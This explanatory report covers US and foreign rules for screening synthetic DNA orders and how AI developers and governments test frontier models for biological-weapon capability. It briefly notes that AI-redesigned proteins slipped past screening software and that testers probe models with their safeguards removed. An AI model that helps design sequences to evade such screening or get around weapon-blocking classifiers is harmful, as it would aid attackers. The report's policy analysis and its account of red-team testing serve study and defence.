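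OSTP planned to introduce the framework in two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against the official lists. From October 13, 2026, they would screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or more and also look for harmful sequences from unlisted organisms. On May 5, 2025, President Trump's order on biological research gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

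*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, shortly before that deadline, described what the administration wanted from the replacement. The rest of the plan aims to remove obstacles for AI developers, but its short biosecurity chapter warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and relies heavily on screening to prevent this. Its most concrete biological recommendation applies to DNA buyers. It would have every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers and synthesis tools with strong sequence and customer checks, and have the government enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own statements. The chapter also asks OSTP to set up a way for suppliers to share information about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers, so that someone rejected by one company can't simply try the next. Its third recommendation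 is that the government evaluate AI models for national security risks.

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Until then, suppliers did not know which rules to prepare for. ASPR's web page said that agencies would revise or replace the framework, while Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still treated the stricter second stage as due on October 13, 2026, and complained that the guidance needed to apply it had never appeared.

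| Rule | Length at which screening starts | What counts as a concern | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | 200 base pairs | Sequences unique to federally controlled agents | Nothing; voluntary |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | 50 nucleotides | Any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity | Nothing; voluntary |
| OSTP framework, 2024 | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Controlled agents, then a wider range | Funding condition; suppliers vouch for themselves |
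| NSTM-6, 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Sequences identified by a federal list and algorithm | Funding condition; federal testing and penalties |

### One order under the 2026 policy

A university biologist with a federal grant to study an enzyme might order a gene of 1,200 nucleotides after the U.S. screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what the policy requires.

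She must buy from a certified "Adherent Supplier", however harmless her enzyme is. The supplier verifies that she is a legitimate customer. Because her gene is longer than 50 nucleotides, the supplier must also check the sequence with a screener (software or a service that compares it with sequences of concern) verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST will keep the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

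An order for synthetic DNA will almost certainly pass screening, and the gene arrives a few days later. If the screener flags the order, it reports the flag directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also investigates and must report any concern it cannot resolve. The 2024 framework left reporting to the supplier, which had some reason to avoid reporting a good customer, so direct reporting by the screener is an improvement. However, unless the screeners are accurate, the authorities will also receive many reports about ordinary research. NIST is supposed to standardize the procedures and time limits.

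The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years. A long period makes sense because investigators might want to trace an engineered pathogen's origin long after someone bought the DNA for it.

If the biologist ignores the policy and buys from a cheaper, uncertified company, she may lose her funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Her violation can also count against the whole university, which risks a fraud case under the False Claims Act, as it does under the July 2026 research policy. A university will probably respond by limiting its purchasing system to certified suppliers, which is much easier than asking each scientist to judge whether an experiment is dangerous.

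The main advance over 2024 is independent checking of suppliers. NIST will test screeners and suppliers by "red-teaming", in which friendly testers try to defeat them. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, but he finds some key terms vague and doubts that its minimum length is strict enough.

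### The same order without federal money

A start-up with only private investors has no grant to lose, so it can buy the same gene from any company it likes. A supplier that also serves universities may well screen the order in the same way, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers may not check, report or record the order at all.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The May 2025 order had aimed to bring such research under screening as well. The 25% figure probably understates the problem, because most people planning an attack have no reason to seek federal funding, although an insider at a federally funded laboratory might order DNA through its purchasing system. The policy affects attackers outside such laboratories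 only if it leads suppliers to screen all customers.

The policy might also lead suppliers to screen private orders. A supplier that has already paid for a verified screener can run private orders through it at little extra cost, and Esvelt hopes that suppliers will. The policy encourages agencies to implement it in a way that promotes screening of all orders, though NTI calls this an aspiration with no enforcement mechanism. Suppliers with only private customers have less incentive to screen, because they would take on the cost and get nothing in return.

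In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, set two targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both customers and orders, and 90% to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be screened competently 72% of the time. The three also want policies and public disclosures to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers are lax, because an attacker would not choose at random. That goal is hard to reconcile with a rule that depends on certification, since scientists have to be able to find out which suppliers are certified.

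### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer lets users make DNA without ordering it from a company that would check the order. The 2024 framework dealt with this mainly at the point of sale. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) explains that makers had to report suspicious orders for the machines as well as for DNA. A check at the sale is useful, but the machine can still be in use after the buyer has left the job, and a trustworthy buyer may have less trustworthy colleagues.

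Under NSTM-6, a certified synthesizer must itself block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, so each sequence gets roughly the same scrutiny as one ordered by mail. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified, which should matter to laboratories that keep confidential work off the internet.

The rule covers only new synthesizers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require this. The number of older machines in use should fall as they wear out, and a requirement to scrap working equipment would have been expensive for laboratories that had done nothing wrong. Still, the policy sets no date by which old machines must be retired, and a discarded one could end up with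 a buyer no manufacturer would have approved.

Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop DNA synthesizers necessary for their 2030 goals. As far as they can tell, no one works full time on securing them.

### Resemblance and function

Until now, most screening has relied on software that finds the known sequence most similar to an order. The supplier treats the order as a possible concern if that sequence belongs to a listed agent. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the first stage of the 2024 framework, a sequence was of concern if its "Best Match" belonged to a controlled agent, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an organism that was not subject to controls.

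The exception exists because living things have many genes in common. A dangerous bacterium has thousands of genes, most of which do ordinary jobs such as copying DNA or digesting sugar, and its harmless relatives often have nearly identical versions. If software flagged every gene from such a bacterium, suppliers would spend their time investigating orders for these ordinary genes.

This kind of matching is quick, but it identifies genes by their source, which is an imperfect guide to danger. It can flag a harmless gene because that gene is distinctive of a listed bacterium, and miss a gene that contributes to disease because its source is not on the list.

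AI makes this weakness more serious. Gammack writes that models are helping scientists create sequences that are longer, more complex and less obviously related to anything in nature. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. A design tool can therefore propose a protein that works much like a natural one but doesn't have a similar sequence. This is very useful to drug developers, but it undermines screening based on resemblance. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, an October 2025 study in *Science* found, in tests done entirely on computers, that screening software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned, and the software's makers released fixes before the study appeared.

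The alternative is to judge a sequence by its function, meaning what it would do inside a living thing. HHS moved toward this in 2023 when it defined sequences of concern by their contribution to disease or toxicity. Ram describes the same change in the second stage of the 2024 framework, which would require suppliers to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous.

This is the right question, but it is much harder to answer because biologists do not know what many genes do. A gene's effect can also depend on the organism that carries it, and the supplier may not know which organism the customer plans to use. Experts can catalog the harmful functions of known sequences from the scientific literature. A new design has no literature, so a screener has to predict its function, probably with a biological AI tool much like the one that produced it. These predictions can be wrong, so a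 supplier has to decide how much confidence to require before delaying an order. HHS seems to have understood this difficulty in 2023, since it asked suppliers to adopt the wider definition only as soon as that was practical.

Under NSTM-6, NIST's list and algorithm will determine which sequences count as dangerous. This spares each supplier from making its own judgment and addresses Ram's complaint that companies had a standard with no instructions. But everyone who uses the same algorithm will make the same mistakes, whereas now a dangerous order that passes at one company might be rejected at another. On the other hand, a correction by NIST could reach every verified screener at once. Whether the shared system is better or worse than separate judgments probably depends on whether somebody keeps it up to date.

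The Hindustan Times commentary likewise argues that screening needs upkeep. A screener that passes a test today may fail in a year, and somebody has to pay for updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. Monrad and colleagues say that technical advances in the six months before November 2026 have already left many screening methods in need of repair, though they are optimistic about the repairs. Although their organization has promoted screening more than almost any other, they also write that it might one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would move their funding elsewhere.

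### Whether NIST can do the work

NIST has to write the standards for screening and customer verification, maintain the list and the algorithm, test screeners and suppliers, set the procedures for reporting, and decide when a benchtop machine may work offline. The policy gives it 340 days for the phase-in and makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy notes that this is a lot of work in a short time, with uncertain funding.

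The agency can build on its existing program on the security of synthetic DNA. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, compares several screening tools on a common set of test sequences from NIST. A verification scheme needs a shared test of this kind. But certifying tools that companies must have to sell to universities is harder than comparing tools that developers have volunteered, because a company that fails will want to know exactly why.

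If delays left NIST with only one or two verified screeners by October 2027, every university in the country would depend on them. If NIST had verified none, the government would have to postpone the rule or stop its grantees from buying DNA. Postponement seems far more likely. The administration missed its deadline for NSTM-6 by over a year, and OSTP had still not published its promised guidance on the 2024 framework days before suppliers were supposed to follow it.

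Esvelt also expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Some of that work is unavoidable, but if the government publishes a clear list of certified suppliers and machines, most purchases should need only a quick check against it. Old synthesizers, collaborations with private companies and DNA passed between laboratories will be harder to handle.

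Gronvall also objects more broadly that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when there are many other ways to alter an organism. She agrees that screening is necessary, but as one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Few supporters of screening would disagree. Sentinel Bio is starting a program on other parts of the supply chain, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and collections of live pathogens. There is still a good case for screening DNA first, because the large suppliers already know how to do it and most of them want the rule.

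### The campaign for a law

On June 3, 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking legislators to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them (reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement from FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter.

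The AI executives could easily support the proposal, because the duty would fall on a different industry. ChinaTalk counts this in favor of screening, which reduces a risk from AI with little burden on AI development. A skeptic could just as well say that AI companies prefer rules for DNA to rules for models. The suppliers' signatures are therefore better evidence that the proposal is workable, though the suppliers also have an interest, because a law would make their cheaper competitors pay costs that the suppliers already bear.

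Two bills would do roughly what the letter asks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026, and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar supports it. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. It would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of all federal biosecurity powers, with a plan to close the gaps. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* lists it as bipartisan and shows that it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. ChinaTalk describes the House effort, led by the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, as narrower than the Senate's.

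Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and aims for enactment early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI's version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would have authority to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

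The history of the 2024 framework is a fairly strong argument for a statute. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, argued that without a statute, "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the market for screening. A supplier that had spent money to meet the 2024 standards had to wait a year and a half to learn what would replace them. NSTM-6 is also an executive policy, so the next president could rewrite it, and it calls for a review at least every four years.

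A law has its own risks. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn of gridlock in Congress, rules that fail to keep up with the technology, and regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Established suppliers might, for example, favor a certification process that small newcomers can't afford. The usual way to keep rules current is to put the duty to screen in the statute and leave the technical details to an agency, as both NTI and ARI propose. Capture is harder to prevent when the companies that know most about screening are the ones that sell DNA.

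If Congress does nothing, the states may act. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would require screening in that state. Gammack gives California credit for trying but thinks different rules in different states would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

A federal law could also set rules for how companies share information about suspicious customers. *America's AI Action Plan* called for such sharing, but a company that warns its competitors about a customer might be wrong, and the customer might sue. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal "safe harbor" to protect companies that exchange such information. Direct reports to the FBI under NSTM-6 partly serve the same purpose as sharing between companies, but they do not alert other suppliers when a company turns a customer away.

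### Britain, the EU, New Zealand and China

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers, benchtop manufacturers and users in October 2024. It resembles the 2023 American guidance and is also voluntary, though ministers have considered making screening a legal requirement. A British law would presumably apply regardless of who paid for the DNA, as the country's rules on genetically modified organisms do. Publicly funded researchers in Britain currently face weaker screening rules than those in America will in October 2027. Privately funded buyers in the two countries face similar rules.

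The EU has no screening requirement in force across its member states. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which is mostly about helping the biotechnology industry grow. Its biosecurity provisions would require companies that sell certain synthetic DNA and RNA, or the machines to make them, to check that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions. Because these duties would fall on the seller, a privately funded start-up would face the same check as a university. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can apply.

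New Zealand has also taken up screening, and Mehta and Hopkins discuss its efforts alongside those of Britain and the EU. A small country can require its own laboratories to buy from careful suppliers, but it has little influence over the standards of foreign suppliers. The United States has much more influence, and Mehta and Hopkins suggest that conditions for selling to American customers could spread screening around the world, because foreign suppliers that want the business will have to meet them.

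That effect would be weakest where suppliers have plenty of other customers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, and its open-weight AI models are harder to control through developer safeguards, so a check on DNA orders would be especially valuable there. China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register certain important equipment and special biological agents on a control list, and forbids individuals to buy or possess them. It is stricter than the American rules in that it applies regardless of funding, but it does not require suppliers to compare each DNA order with a database of dangerous sequences.

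ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI. It argues that the subject is narrow, fairly easy to verify and unlikely to threaten either side's main interests. The proposal is plausible, but neither government could verify much unless the other let somebody test its suppliers.

Zakaria and colleagues find that only a small fraction of known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. They attribute this mostly to governments never having considered the question, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, and less to opposition. If they are right, help with software and model rules might increase screening considerably without much pressure. For now, if an American supplier refuses an order, the customer can look for a supplier abroad.

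## Testing general-purpose AI models for biological capability

DNA screening places duties on the companies that make DNA and the people who buy it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American policy of November 2026 does not necessarily place any on the developer of a model that helped design the sequence. To cover the models themselves, governments and developers now test what a model can do and attach duties to the result, a method the older biosecurity frameworks lacked. Developers still run most of the tests and write most of the thresholds, though some are now legally bound by what they wrote.

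### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which added safeguards are required. For example, a developer might decide to filter a model's answers and guard its parameters more closely if the model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The closest older equivalent is the list of select agents, which also attaches duties to something dangerous.

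| | List of controlled agents | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Possession or transfer of a listed agent | A judgment that a model has reached a stated level of ability |
| Who decides | Federal officials | Usually the developer |
| What follows | Registration, background checks, inspections and criminal penalties | Filters on answers, tighter security, limits on who may use the model |
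| How outsiders can check | Inspectors visit the laboratory | They rely on what the developer publishes or shares |

A threshold describes an ability without naming an organism, so it can cover a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. The July 2026 rules on dangerous experiments have the same advantage, but they also depend on judgment. Testers can't settle whether a model gives "significant help" the way an inspector can settle what is in a freezer by testing the contents, because they have to choose the tasks, work out how to get the best performance from the model, and decide how much they can conclude from the results about a real attack.

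A laboratory trial with beginners would provide the most direct evidence, but the only large one so far tested models from mid-2025 and reported its results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Developers therefore rely mostly on quicker substitutes, such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* counted the biological tests in developers' published documents and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI values benchmarks because they allow comparisons over time and between companies, and because readers can usually see sample questions. It found that developers published too little about other kinds of test for anyone to interpret the results.

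### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty

The U.S. government first tried to extend biosecurity policy to general-purpose AI models in October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order dealt with AI in general, and *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that readers might be surprised to find biosecurity in it. According to a U.S. Senate (2024) letter about extreme risks from AI, the order required NIST to write guidance on evaluating biological and cyber harms, and the Department of Energy to develop tools for assessing whether a model's output could lead to biological and similar threats.

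The order's strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require companies to report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe their plans for training very large models, how they protected the models' parameters, and what red-teaming had found. Until NIST's guidance was ready, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use.

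The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is practical because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before training starts, when it can't yet know what the model will be able to do. But the amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, since a later model can often match an earlier one with less.

The order required companies to report the results of tests they had run, but it didn't require them to run biological tests, and they could release a model whatever the results were.

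The same order required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might be misused to develop weapons of mass destruction. In its April 2024 report, the department concluded that AI could lower barriers for attackers of every skill level, and that limits in existing biological and chemical rules could increase the danger. It mainly recommended closer cooperation between agencies, AI developers and scientists. The report was in effect a preparedness review of AI and, like most such reviews, was not binding on anyone outside the government.

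President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover all the leading developers or require anyone to publish test results.

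Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine an advanced model before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars interpreting the testing framework as creating mandatory licensing.

The 2026 order also selects models by their ability in cyber operations. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong in both, so this gap may matter little at first. It would matter more if a developer deliberately limited its model's cyber skills.

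The government has occasionally gone beyond requests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Although that case concerned hacking rather than biology, it suggests that developers cannot treat federal requests as entirely optional, even without a licensing law.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

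Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The institute's own specialists test leading models, including for chemical and biological misuse, often before release. But it has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or order a change, so its access depends on the developers' consent.

The Commerce Department turned the American counterpart, its AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Carvao (2025) described this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations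 of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The two institutes tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that the model could match human experts on some research tasks when the testers gave it software for analyzing biological data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. SecureBio's virology test produced a similar result, which strengthens the finding because AISI designed its tests separately. But both results concern what a model knows, and the laboratory trial showed that beginners may be able to use little of that knowledge in the laboratory.

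Government agencies know more about past weapons programs and current threats than any developer does, so they can better judge which kinds of help from a model would matter. They also have no product to sell. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but NIST says it works with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. Both institutes are limited because a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part.

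### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The developers' own thresholds distinguish, in slightly different words, between helping people make weapons that already exist and helping them invent new ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. High capability calls for safeguards before release, and Critical capability for safeguards during development as well. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as the company's strongest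 up to then. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests and protections.)

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with limited resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company sets an alert threshold below this level so that further testing and added protections can begin before a model reaches the level itself. In August 2025, one version of Gemini 2.5 reached the alert threshold.

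Anthropic's two levels are CB-1, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for models that could help make new ones. Anthropic first applied stricter protections against such misuse to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It called the decision precautionary because the model's improving test results had made it hard to be confident they were unnecessary.

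A company can change a voluntary threshold at any time. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as a "voluntary framework". On May 26, 2026, the company revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). In June it released its next major model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 with full safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. The company judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

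Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the threshold to produce that answer, and there are good reasons to refine a definition as understanding improves. But outsiders would have more confidence in the result if someone other than the developer had approved the change. By comparison, officials who want to alter the select agent list must propose the change publicly and take comments.

### The decision on Claude Opus 5.5

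Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and assessed it against both thresholds. Testers evaluated the underlying model without the additional safeguards that ordinary users encounter, to measure what it could do if those safeguards failed.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 began with known weapons. Anthropic (2026) writes on its transparency page that the model is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively" treated as able to provide significant help. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, which isn't quite the same as finding that it has them. In its account of Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, the company said it was hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold.

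It is reasonable for Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous without proof, because wrongly treating it as safe could cause far greater harm than wrongly refusing some scientists' requests, and that harm could be impossible to undo. Laboratory results from beginners have not settled whether the danger is real, so a company that waited for proof might wait through several generations of models.

For new weapons, the comparison was with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 scored about the same overall. Experts who tried to use it for such work found that it had not overcome the weaknesses that counted against the earlier model:

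- It struggled to come up with genuinely new ideas.
- It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts.
- It made scientific errors that users missed if they lacked expertise in the field.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model does not have CB-2 capabilities, because these failures limit how far it can substitute for scarce human expertise.

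The word "substitute" matters because a group with money and a trained biologist may not need a model that replaces the biologist. It may only need one that speeds up her work, and she would catch some errors that an amateur would miss. Anthropic evidently recognizes this, since it wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" even though it placed the model below the higher threshold, CB-2.

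This probably explains why the safeguards on Opus 5.5 go beyond those Anthropic uses for other CB-1 models. All CB-1 models have classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. Opus 5.5 also has "expanded" biological safeguards, which restrict some legitimate research that could be used to cause harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are less capable at research, have only the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic therefore has an intermediate level of protection between its two thresholds, for models it considers too capable for the ordinary safeguards but not capable enough for CB-2.

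The boundary of this intermediate level is hard to judge from outside. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on an earlier model's system card, Zvi noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology but did not receive the expanded safeguards. He asked why Fable 5 needed them if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic answered that Opus 5 had other weaknesses, such as wasting effort on checking itself and overcomplicating tasks. These weaknesses matter in a long research project, but they could disappear fairly quickly in a later version.

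### What outside reviewers could check

Much of the result for Opus 5.5 came from the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, so the quality of that decision matters. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Most of the case rested on experts' opinions of the model's ideas and judgment. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on the model's usefulness for chemical weapons.

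The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, in which people and models both designed RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by the cost of the people's time and the model's computing. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of the model than the testers did. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the model's computing allowance or show how scores change with it.

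Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its biological and chemical findings before release, though it had given outsiders a near-final version to assess for other risks. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and a company called Frontier Design as external evaluators but does not specify what each tested. METR's published role concerned automated AI research.

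SecureBio, an outside organization, has reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports periodically to argue that its overall level of risk is acceptable. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want similar assessments for every major release. They propose that an assessor should at least see all the unpublished data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion about the risk. Dangerous details could stay private. SecureBio has the expertise to do this, but it also sells tests to AI developers, so it is not fully independent of the industry.

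Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research in any field. METR had access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support that claim. The review shows that a reviewer with such access can find fault with an argument that general readers cannot check for themselves, although it was not about biological weapons.

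### Which duties are law

The US Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI models. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few US states, and they treat biological threats as one of several catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Legal force | What it means for biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
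| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers must have a similar framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
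| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Review before release, for models selected by cyber ability |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the 2023 American reporting duty. A developer that offers such a model in Europe must evaluate it and reduce the risks, wherever the company is based. The code of practice explains how. A signatory sets its own risk levels, decides in advance which are unacceptable, and sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which can therefore see evidence that isn't public. A developer that doesn't sign the code must comply with the Act by some other means.

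California also leaves the choice of thresholds to developers. SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If a company violates its framework, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

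Holding companies to their own promises is a clever arrangement when legislators don't know where to set the threshold, because the state can notice that a company skipped a promised test without having its own virologists. But a company that promises little can easily comply. New York has taken a similar approach, with an oversight office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois legislators took up frontier AI in SB 315.

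The laws already seem to have influenced how companies write their frameworks. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026, covers the same four risks as the EU code: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company has a Frontier Compliance Framework with nearly the same list, alongside its voluntary policy. The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are part of the voluntary policy.

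President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, but the auditors could become important if they examine biological testing.

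In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The proposal's first category of risk is biological weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the abilities that speed up drug discovery could also make it cheaper and easier for attackers to develop dangerous viruses. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

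The proposal would fix the main weakness of the state laws, since a regulator could overrule a developer's judgment about its own model. Anthropic would also benefit, because its competitors would have to pay for precautions it already takes. The financial criteria would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic reasons that, as far as anyone now knows, only very large developers can train a model that dangerous. Smaller developers may become able to as training gets cheaper, and Anthropic expects the covered risks and requirements to need adjustment over time.

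### Self-assessment and secrecy

The obvious objection to this system is that developers evaluate their own models. Few people would trust the select agent program if laboratories inspected themselves. A company that finds its model above a threshold has to add costly safeguards or delay a product, so it has a financial reason to find the model below the threshold.

Some critics think AI developers are biased toward overstating the danger. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the pseudonymous writer Cremieux accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while showing the public little evidence that it understands biology. He fears that this could provoke onerous regulation. Exaggerating the danger can also be good publicity, because a model that might help build a weapon sounds powerful.

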